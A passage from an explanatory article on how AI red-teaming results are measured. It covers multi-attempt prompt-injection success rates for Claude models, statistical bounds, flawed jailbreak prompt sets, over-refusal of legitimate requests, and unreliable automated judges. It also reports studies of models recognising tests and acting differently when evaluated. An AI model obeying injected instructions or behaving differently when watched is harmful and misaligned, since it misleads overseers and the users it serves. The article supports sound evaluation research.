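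The 50% figure also depends on how the tester found the better template. If a tester picks the highest-scoring template and reports its score on the same requests used to choose it, luck inflates the score. For example, suppose 50 templates each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each one on 20 requests. If the results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one template will succeed on five or more requests, a measured rate of at least 25%. Its expected rate on new requests is still 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues call a score on the original requests "in-sample" and a score on new ones "transfer".

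One study found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Readers usually can't fix this themselves, because converting one kind of rate into another requires a record of every attempt on every goal. The study needed its own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### The same one-shot rate can hide different risks

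Even with a clear definition, a one-shot rate doesn't determine the best-of-*K* rate. For example, two systems could each have a one-shot rate of 2% over 100 prompts. With system A, each prompt succeeds on 2% of attempts. With system B, two prompts always succeed and the other 98 never do.

| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
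| 200 | 98% | 2% |

A patient attacker with one particular goal would much rather face system A. System B's developer can concentrate on two known failures, but an attacker who finds either of those prompts can use it every time. The 2% average doesn't show this difference, so a tester who has repeated each prompt should also report how the successes were spread across prompts.

In a real system, *p* varies from prompt to prompt, and the best-of-*K* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> over all prompts. That average is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average *p*, because extra attempts add little for a prompt that already succeeds often and nothing for one that never succeeds. System A therefore has the highest best-of-*K* rate possible with a 2% one-shot rate and independent tries.

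### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test by Gray Swan that measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked well against several models. The rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

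If every attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 4.7%, the success rate would have been about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The published rate is fairly close to this prediction for 10 attempts but far lower for 100. The most likely reason is that some goals were much harder to reach than others.

For example, suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the other 37%. The expected success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Other mixtures fit equally well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the goals were unreachable. If each attempt on those goals instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, these three rates would hardly change, but the rate after 10,000 attempts would be about 86%. A rate at 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who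 can make many thousands would succeed.

The published rates also show that the attacker's chance of success per attempt fell as attempts continued. The share of goals not yet reached dropped from 95.3% after the first attempt to 66.4% after the tenth, which corresponds to a success rate of about 3.9% per attempt on the remaining goals. Between the 10th and 100th attempts, the equivalent rate was only about 0.65%, by which time most of the easy goals had been reached.

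### Attackers who learn from their failures

Independence is a poor assumption when the attacker adapts. Someone who reads a refusal and rewrites the prompt may have a better chance on the next attempt, while someone who keeps varying a hopeless idea may have almost none. If *h<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that attempt *k* succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed, the best-of-*K* rate is

$$1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_K).$$

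This reduces to the earlier formula only if *h<sub>k</sub>* is the same for every attempt. Learning raises *h<sub>k</sub>* from one attempt to the next, but as the attacker reaches the easier goals, the harder ones remain, which lowers the average.

Gray Swan's 100-attempt test used attacks that people had already written. Anthropic warns in the same document that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better. It also reports separate tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that revises its prompt injections over up to 200 attempts. The table gives the results without extra safeguards. "Extended" means the model reasoned at length before acting. The last column shows the success rate that 200 independent attempts would give if each had the same chance of success as the first.

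| Model and mode | Setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Uniform, independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended | Coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | Coding | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended | Coding | 17.7% | 70.0% | Over 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | Coding | 29.9% | 87.5% | Over 99% |
| Opus 4.5, extended | Computer use | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | Computer use | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
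| Sonnet 4.5, extended | Computer use | 14.2% | 85.7% | Over 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | Computer use | 28.4% | 85.7% | Over 99% |

Even though the attacker learned, the 200-attempt rates were well below the uniform ones wherever any attack succeeded. Differences between scenarios evidently outweighed whatever Shade gained by learning. But 200 attempts raised Opus 4.5's rate in standard mode from under 1% to 17.5% for coding and 28.6% for computer use, so its one-shot rates don't measure what a persistent attacker could do.

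The choice of rate can also change whether a defence appears effective. In the computer-use test, extended reasoning halved Sonnet 4.5's one-shot rate but made no difference after 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards also seem to help against an attacker with one attempt but do little against one with 200. They reduced the one-shot rate in extended mode from 14.2% to 9.1%, but after 200 attempts the rate was 92.9% with the safeguards and 85.7% without them.

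Which rate matters more depends on the attack. A fraudster who can keep messaging the bank's assistant has many attempts at one target, so the best-of-*K* rate matters more, where *K* is the number of attempts possible before the bank would lock the account. A criminal who hides an instruction on a public web page has one attempt at each agent that reads it, so the one-shot rate matters more. Even a one-shot rate of 0.7% would mean 700 hijacked agents if 100,000 read the page.

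### Comparing rates from one model to the next

A newer model may have a higher attack success rate because the attacks have improved. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.0% on computer use with extended reasoning, but Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.5 document that it would develop stronger attacks because the existing ones no longer exposed any weakness in that mode. If it did so before testing Opus 4.6, the stronger attacks may account for some or all of the increase. Only running the same attacks on both models could show whether the newer one is less secure.

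Comparisons between developers are harder still. A VentureBeat table comparing Anthropic's red teaming with OpenAI's lists a one-attempt "coding" rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 next to 89% for GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it. The 4.7% comes from Gray Swan's benchmark for agents that use tools, whereas Anthropic's one-attempt rates for coding were 0.3% and 0.7%. The row therefore mislabels one result and compares two models under different tests.

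Later tests changed the number of attempts and the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Those two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after 10 attempts unless the attacks were also the same. Anthropic says it assessed prompt injection for Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark.

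Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a success rate for Mythos doesn't carry over to Fable, the version the public uses. Each section of the card states which of the two the company tested.

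Anthropic's browser tests use yet another denominator. Its internal attacker gets 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic divides the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered. It excludes the rest because models take different routes through a website and may never open the page that contains the attack. The rate therefore estimates the chance that an attack hijacks the model once the model encounters it. Suppose one model encounters 80 attacks and is hijacked by 8, while another encounters 40 and is hijacked by 6. The first has the lower rate, 10% against 15%, but was hijacked more times. A user who wants to know the overall risk also needs to know how likely the model is to encounter an attack.

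### Zero successes and other small samples

Chance affects every success rate, and it is easiest to overlook when the rate is zero. If each of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

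The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This makes 3/*n* a 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were higher, *n* attacks would all fail less than one time in twenty. After 30 failed attacks the bound is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attacks without a success.

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. If the attacker had many attempts in each scenario, as in Anthropic's earlier browser tests, *n* is still 129 and the bound applies to the best-of-*K* rate. The bound also applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test. It accounts for sampling error, but not for attacks nobody thought of or successes the judge missed.

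Opus 4.5's 0.0% in the computer-use test deserves more caution. All the 200-attempt rates in that test, with and without safeguards, are multiples of 1/14 (28.6% is 4/14 and 92.9% is 13/14), so the test probably had only 14 scenarios. With no successes in 14, the exact upper bound is about 19%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 21% because it runs slightly high for small samples.) Making 200 attempts in each scenario doesn't increase the number of scenarios sampled.

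If the test did have 14 scenarios, some of the differences between rates are also smaller than they look. Safeguards reduced Opus 4.5's rate in standard mode from 28.6% to 14.3%, which would be a fall from four scenarios to two. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 8% to 58% without safeguards and 2% to 43% with them. Sonnet 4.5's puzzling increase, from 85.7% without safeguards to 92.9% with them, would be a difference of one scenario.

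### The tested prompts or all prompts like them

Repeated attempts cause a related problem in ordinary scans. Suppose a tester sends each of the 100 prompts from the earlier example 50 times to both systems A and B. Each test will produce about 100 successes in 5,000 attempts. If the tester treats the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 2.4% for both systems. That interval is reasonable for system A, but system B's result depends entirely on how many prompts that always succeed the set happened to include. Finding two such prompts in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 0.2% to 7% among similar prompts, and repeating the same 100 prompts can't narrow that range.

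*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) provides terms for this difference. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all questions of the same sort. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because the benchmark's makers could have picked different questions. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, when a company tests two chatbots on a scanner's list of attack prompts, one may clearly do better on that list without there being good evidence that it would do better on another.

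Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields. In a simple version, the probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* that model *j* answers question *i* correctly depends on the model's ability *θ<sub>j</sub>* and the question's difficulty *b<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i.$$

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, so it can support conclusions beyond the benchmark. It can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the models that NIST tested averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", their results were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions, somewhat like system B's. On "Formal Fallacies", their results were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions,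 which is closer to system A.

The paper tests 22 models on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but includes no attacks. A scan that collects several replies to each fixed prompt has the same structure, so a tester could apply the method by counting successful attacks instead of correct answers. The method suits adaptive attacks less well because each new prompt depends on earlier replies and so isn't a repeat of the same item.

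Such a model can also be unreliable for predicting what happens after many attempts. The simple version gives every prompt some chance of success, so its predicted best-of-*K* rate always climbs towards 100% as *K* grows. That prediction would be badly wrong for a system like B, where 98 prompts in 100 never succeed.

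## Do the test prompts represent the harms and systems at issue?

A statistical model like NIST's can estimate how a system would respond to more prompts of the same sort, but it can't show whether such prompts are relevant to the harm. A test has content validity if its items properly represent its subject. A tester can check a set of attack prompts for this by imagining, for each prompt, that the system answers in full. If that answer wouldn't amount to the harm, the prompt doesn't belong in the set.

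### "Harmful" prompts that aren't harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues had drawn 16 categories of forbidden use from the policies of Google, OpenAI and other large providers, and written ten prompts for each. Without any jailbreak, the baseline rates for the eight models ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the baseline was as high as 80% to 94%.

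The adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A model can answer both without violating the providers' policies under any reasonable reading, so such rates don't necessarily mean that the models had almost no safeguards.

The political category has similar problems. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Under that version, users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline,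 and answering two would clearly be acceptable.

The clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer. Most of the borderline prompts begin with "Can you", so a model may treat them as questions about its abilities. When prompted about whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 answered yes and requested details, apparently interpreting the campaign as a marketing one. Another prompt was a request for persuasive telephone scripts. Llama 3 responded with a simple template, with blanks for the candidate's name and the office, that would do little to help anyone win an election.

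Even if all seven borderline prompts count, only eight of the ten prompts could produce a violation. A success rate above 80% must therefore include answers that broke no rule, unless some answers went beyond what the prompts asked for. One team made these judgments about one category, and a stricter reader might say that even general campaign advice "facilitates" campaigning.

Harmless prompts can also reverse a safety ranking. Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts in a test are harmless. Model A answers all 30 and refuses the 70 harmful ones, so its attack success rate is 30%. Model B answers ten harmless prompts and ten harmful ones, so its rate is 20%. Model B appears safer, even though it is the only one that answered harmful prompts.

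Prompts also have to suit the application. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a test of a banking chatbot needs prompts about banking and finance, and suggest reporting a separate success rate for prompts outside that domain. They also warn against comparing different applications by their success rates alone. For example, a bank's assistant that leaks account details and a recipe chatbot that swears might both have a success rate of 5%, though the harms are different.

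### Harms that people disagree about

For some harms, reasonable people disagree about what belongs in the test. Feffer and colleagues call these "dissentive risks", and Chouldechova and colleagues give stereotyping and hate speech as examples. A definition of toxic speech written for the United States may not fit a British chatbot.

A benchmark can at least use written definitions of harm by taking them from laws and official policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), which its maker can update automatically as rules change, does this for 335 risks. But governments also disagree about what counts as harmful. One of the benchmark's risk groups is labelled "Disrupting Social Order (China-unique)", and a reply that breaks a Chinese rule on social order may be ordinary political speech elsewhere.

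The benchmark scores each reply from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. On automated decision-making, nine of the 12 models that answered the prompts themselves scored below 0.10. Their developers may have neglected this risk, or they may not consider such requests harmful. The overall score averages these results with those for violent acts and weapons, so two models can get the same overall score but refuse very different kinds of requests.

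A tester can't settle such disagreements but can make them visible, for example by having several people label each prompt separately, reporting how often they disagree, and keeping the contested categories out of the headline figure.

### Counting refusals as safety

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. According to Scale Labs, the research group of the testing company Scale AI, most safety benchmarks treat refusal as an unambiguous success. Scale Labs' *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined the downside of refusals in cybersecurity, using 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending networks. Models tended to refuse legitimate defensive requests when the wording resembled that of an attack.

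Companies sometimes accept such refusals on purpose. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the filters for its model Claude Fable 5, which block many harmless cybersecurity requests that the company would prefer to allow. Widening the margin should lower the attack success rate but turn away more legitimate users. A test that uses only harmful prompts will measure the drop in successful attacks but not the increase in mistaken refusals.

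Scale's own cyber-misuse exercise tries to measure both kinds of mistake. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that graders score the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

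The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a model writes a working scanner, the failure is medium-severity when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. Scale tests for this by writing four versions of each topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models. The worst, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These percentages count only violations, so a model could score below 1% either by telling attackers from defenders or by refusing nearly everyone. The prompts were also single messages, although Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations and testing the model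 as a coding agent.

A reply can be safe without being a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to keep their answers safe instead of deciding whether to refuse the request. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way was about as safe on malicious prompts as one trained to refuse, but its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A model asked how to get into an ex-partner's email account, for example, might explain how the user can secure their own. A test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would penalise that answer.

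### From the model to the application

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* because their providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore apply to the filtered services and don't show how either model would have replied. A company that uses the same model through a service with different filters can't rely on these scores.

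Results from a bare model don't carry over to an application either. The bank's system prompt may make the assistant refuse anything unrelated to banking, which would stop many generic attacks. But a prompt set for bare models is unlikely to include a request to send money to a new payee, since a bare model can't move money. The attack success rate on the bare model may therefore be too high for some harms and not measure others at all.

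Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testers should judge a product against its own safety specification and test the whole system. Their argument is about priorities, and the difference between the success rates for the bare model and the finished application will vary by application. The bank can measure this difference for its own assistant by sending the same prompts to both, but it would still need extra prompts to test the assistant's tools.

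### Prompts that age

Public prompts become less useful as developers train models against them, and *AIR-BENCH Live* gives some idea of how much. Naphade had language models rewrite the prompts of the 2024 edition, then tested 14 models on both sets in English, with the same judge. The average safety score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts, or about 0.07 lower without the two models whose filters blocked everything. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose slightly. But the new prompts also had a more realistic style, and half of them opened with an appeal to authority, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the age of the old prompts.

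*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a much larger gap in a test of ten "guardrail" models, which are filters that classify prompts as safe or harmful. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The smallest gap for any of the ten was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the filters' training data.

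But the two sets differ in other ways. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any leakage. The difference in the share of harmless prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Even if it classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts, but it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. However, many of the new prompts were disguised as business or research requests, which may have made them harder to catch. To isolate the effect of leakage, Young would have needed new prompts that matched the old ones in style and difficulty.

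### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera. This awareness is sometimes visible when a model writes out its reasoning before answering and notes there that the user may be testing it.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied remarks by the open model Qwen3-32B that it was being tested. The study used about 500 replies to each of 55 harmful prompts that had often led to such remarks. The model refused in 34.7% of replies that didn't mention a test, 42.6% of those that described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% of those that described the user as testing its safety. This doesn't prove that the remarks caused the refusals, because a blatantly harmful prompt could make both more likely.

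Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted remarks into model reasoning that had contained none. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the remark was about following complex instructions or about the ability to refuse. They conclude that thinking of a test of abilities makes the model more compliant than thinking of a safety test, although the effects have the opposite signs in one passage of their results.

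Other experiments suggest that the remarks themselves have little effect. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model mentioned a test. Holding those neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated the remarks and made the model refuse less, even in replies that wouldn't have contained a remark. Feng and colleagues attribute only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals to the loss of the remarks. The same neurons also contribute directly to refusing, and preserving that contribution restored about half of the lost refusals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a similar result from Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing such remarks in open models had at most small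 effects.

It isn't even clear that models generally behave better when they expect a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader, but only 12.2% of those that said the situation was real. The difference was statistically significant in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction.

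Counting a model's remarks about being tested is also a poor way to measure how often it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used a method that translates internal activity into text, and detected awareness in more than 5% of cases on ten of 16 evaluations, against a background rate of 4% in ordinary use. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. These figures don't measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

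A model's ability to recognize a jailbreak test matters only if the tester's prompts look more like a test than a real attacker's do. A criminal who copies a prompt from a public benchmark may arouse as much suspicion as the tester, but one who invents a detailed and plausible story may not. In *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3*, the model mentioned testing more often in response to bare harmful requests than to realistic prompts with plenty of context. A tester who uses only bare requests may therefore underestimate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

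### Using an imperfect set to spot regressions

Many developers who know their test prompts are flawed still run the same ones after every update. They argue that they only want to know whether the system has got worse, and that the flaws affect the old and new versions equally.

That is reasonable if the tester keeps the judge, settings and number of attempts the same, and the developer hasn't trained the new version on the prompts. The tester also has to look at which replies changed. Suppose the bank's assistant answered 20 of 200 prompts before an update and 32 afterwards, raising the "attack success rate" from 10% to 16%. If the 12 new answers reveal account details, the update has damaged the assistant's safeguards. If they are polite replies to harmless questions it used to refuse, the update has improved the assistant despite the higher rate.

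An unchanged score is weaker evidence. If filters block every prompt, as they did for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind them could lose all its safety training without changing the score. A prompt set written before the assistant could make payments can't show that an update has made payments easier to hijack.

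## How accurately do judges decide whether an attack succeeded?

A success rate can also rise after an update because the judge makes new mistakes. Suppose the bank's old model refused with "I can't help with that". The new model refuses just as often but writes "That's outside what I do here". A judge that searches for the old phrase will count every new refusal as a successful attack.

### Rules, models and people

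Many early jailbreak studies used this kind of rule. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes it as cheap to run and fully reproducible, but a weak sign of whether the model complied. Other researchers used classifiers built to detect toxic text, which can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and pass a politely worded guide to committing a crime.

A language model can judge an attack by comparing the reply with the request. Some developers train a model just for this task, such as the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Others give written instructions to a general-purpose model. In the simplest case, the model gives one overall verdict. StrongReject, a more structured judge, scores refusals as zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions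 and scores the answer to each. For a request to write a phishing email, the sub-questions might cover the false sender, the reason for urgency and the link.

Researchers usually test these judges against human labels, but people also make mistakes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had five red teamers at the research organisation FAR.AI label 600 replies. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The team then relabelled the 84 replies where the human and the automated judge disagreed, without showing reviewers the earlier verdicts. This changed 18 labels and lowered the judge's overall error rate from 14% to 11%. The team did not recheck the replies where the human and the judge had agreed, so relabelling could only improve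 the judge's score.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Let *a* be the true success rate. True successes make up *a* of all replies, and the judge counts a share TPR of them. Failed attacks make up the other 1 − *a*, and the judge counts a share FPR of those. The expected success rate is therefore

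$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look safer. In their example, half of the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected success rates based on the judge's decisions are 46% and 60%. The table shows the errors that produce these figures for 1,000 attacks on each system.

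| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| True successes that the judge counts | 380 (76%) | 450 (90%) |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts | 80 (16%) | 150 (30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both a rule-based judge and a language-model judge often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as a successful attack, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Accuracy can also depend on the attack method. Jailbreaks that add strings of odd characters may produce more garbled replies, which common judges sometimes count as successes.

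Whether a judge overstates or understates the success rate depends on the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel:

$$a = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}.$$

The judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below this point and understates it when the true rate is above. The point is 40% for system A and 75% for system B, so if the true rate is 50% for both, the judge's estimate is too low for A and too high for B.

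When true successes are rare, nearly all replies are failed attacks, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones. Suppose a judge catches 90% of true successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the judge counts 9 of them plus about 50 failed attacks. The reported success rate is 5.9% instead of 1%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false.

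This can also hide most of the benefit of a good defence. If a new filter cuts the true rate from 10% to 1%, the rate measured by the same judge falls from 13.5% to 5.9%. The filter stops nine in ten of the attacks that used to work, but appears to stop little more than half. As a system becomes harder to attack, its developer needs a judge with a lower FPR.

### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for *a*:

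$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B.

Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a judge grading answers to questions accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge marks 30% of all answers as correct, the corrected estimate is zero, because it would mark 30% as correct even if every answer were wrong. About 200 human labels, split equally between correct and wrong answers, would narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10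 percentage points. With fewer labels, the interval would be wider, however many answers the judge graded.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes ten points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting TPR − FPR, and how much it differs between models, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison.

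A judge's accuracy can vary widely depending on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions from a standard test, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

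For example, if the tester measures the judge's errors only on system A and uses them to correct the results for both A and B, A's corrected rate is 50% and B's is 73%. The correction widens a false gap of 14 percentage points to 23.

### One set of replies, four judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on the same 596 replies from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each reply, and by majority vote about 45% were successful attacks. The last column of the table shows the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from Gao's figures.

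| Judge | True successes caught | Flagged replies that were real successes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Someone who saw only the last row would think this set contained hardly any successful attacks. The table shows how badly an unchecked judge can do. However, the three general-purpose models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions may do much better.

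For a judge that flags too many replies as successes, Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes). For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure. The correction works in this case because Gao measured the precision on the same replies.

The classifier's precision would be much lower on a system where few attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 2% and the classifier's TPR and FPR stayed at about 97% and 16%, the measured rate would be 18%. Multiplying by the old precision would reduce that only to 15%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 2%.

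Mu found much better results for some judges in a comparison of six on two sets of human-labelled replies. The five judges that needed a language model all used the same one. JADES did best, with accuracies of 92% and 95% and false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject came second, with accuracies of 90% and 93%. The JADES team built one of the two sets, which may have favoured their judge, but JADES also did best on the other set.

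Accuracy can still be misleading. Mu's second set contains 330 replies, of which 73 are true successes, so a judge that labelled every attack a failure would be 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was 86% accurate, but 35% of the replies it flagged were not successes, and it missed about a quarter of the true successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the success rate based on its labels would have been about 26%, close to the true 22%. That might be good enough for estimating the overall rate, but a developer who used the flagged replies as a repair list would waste much of their time on false alarms and miss some successful attacks.

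### garak's own judges

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues tested the judges that come with version 0.13.2 of garak. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then compared the verdicts of garak's default judges with those of a language model, Grok-4.1.

The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in each of the 22 categories where the choice of judge mattered, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for "Continuation" to 97% for "Misleading", a category of attacks meant to get a model to support false claims.

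To find out which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories. Garak's default judges matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The default judge for "Misleading" matched only 2% of the time. Guessing would have matched far more often, so that judge and GPT-5.2 were probably using nearly opposite definitions of success.

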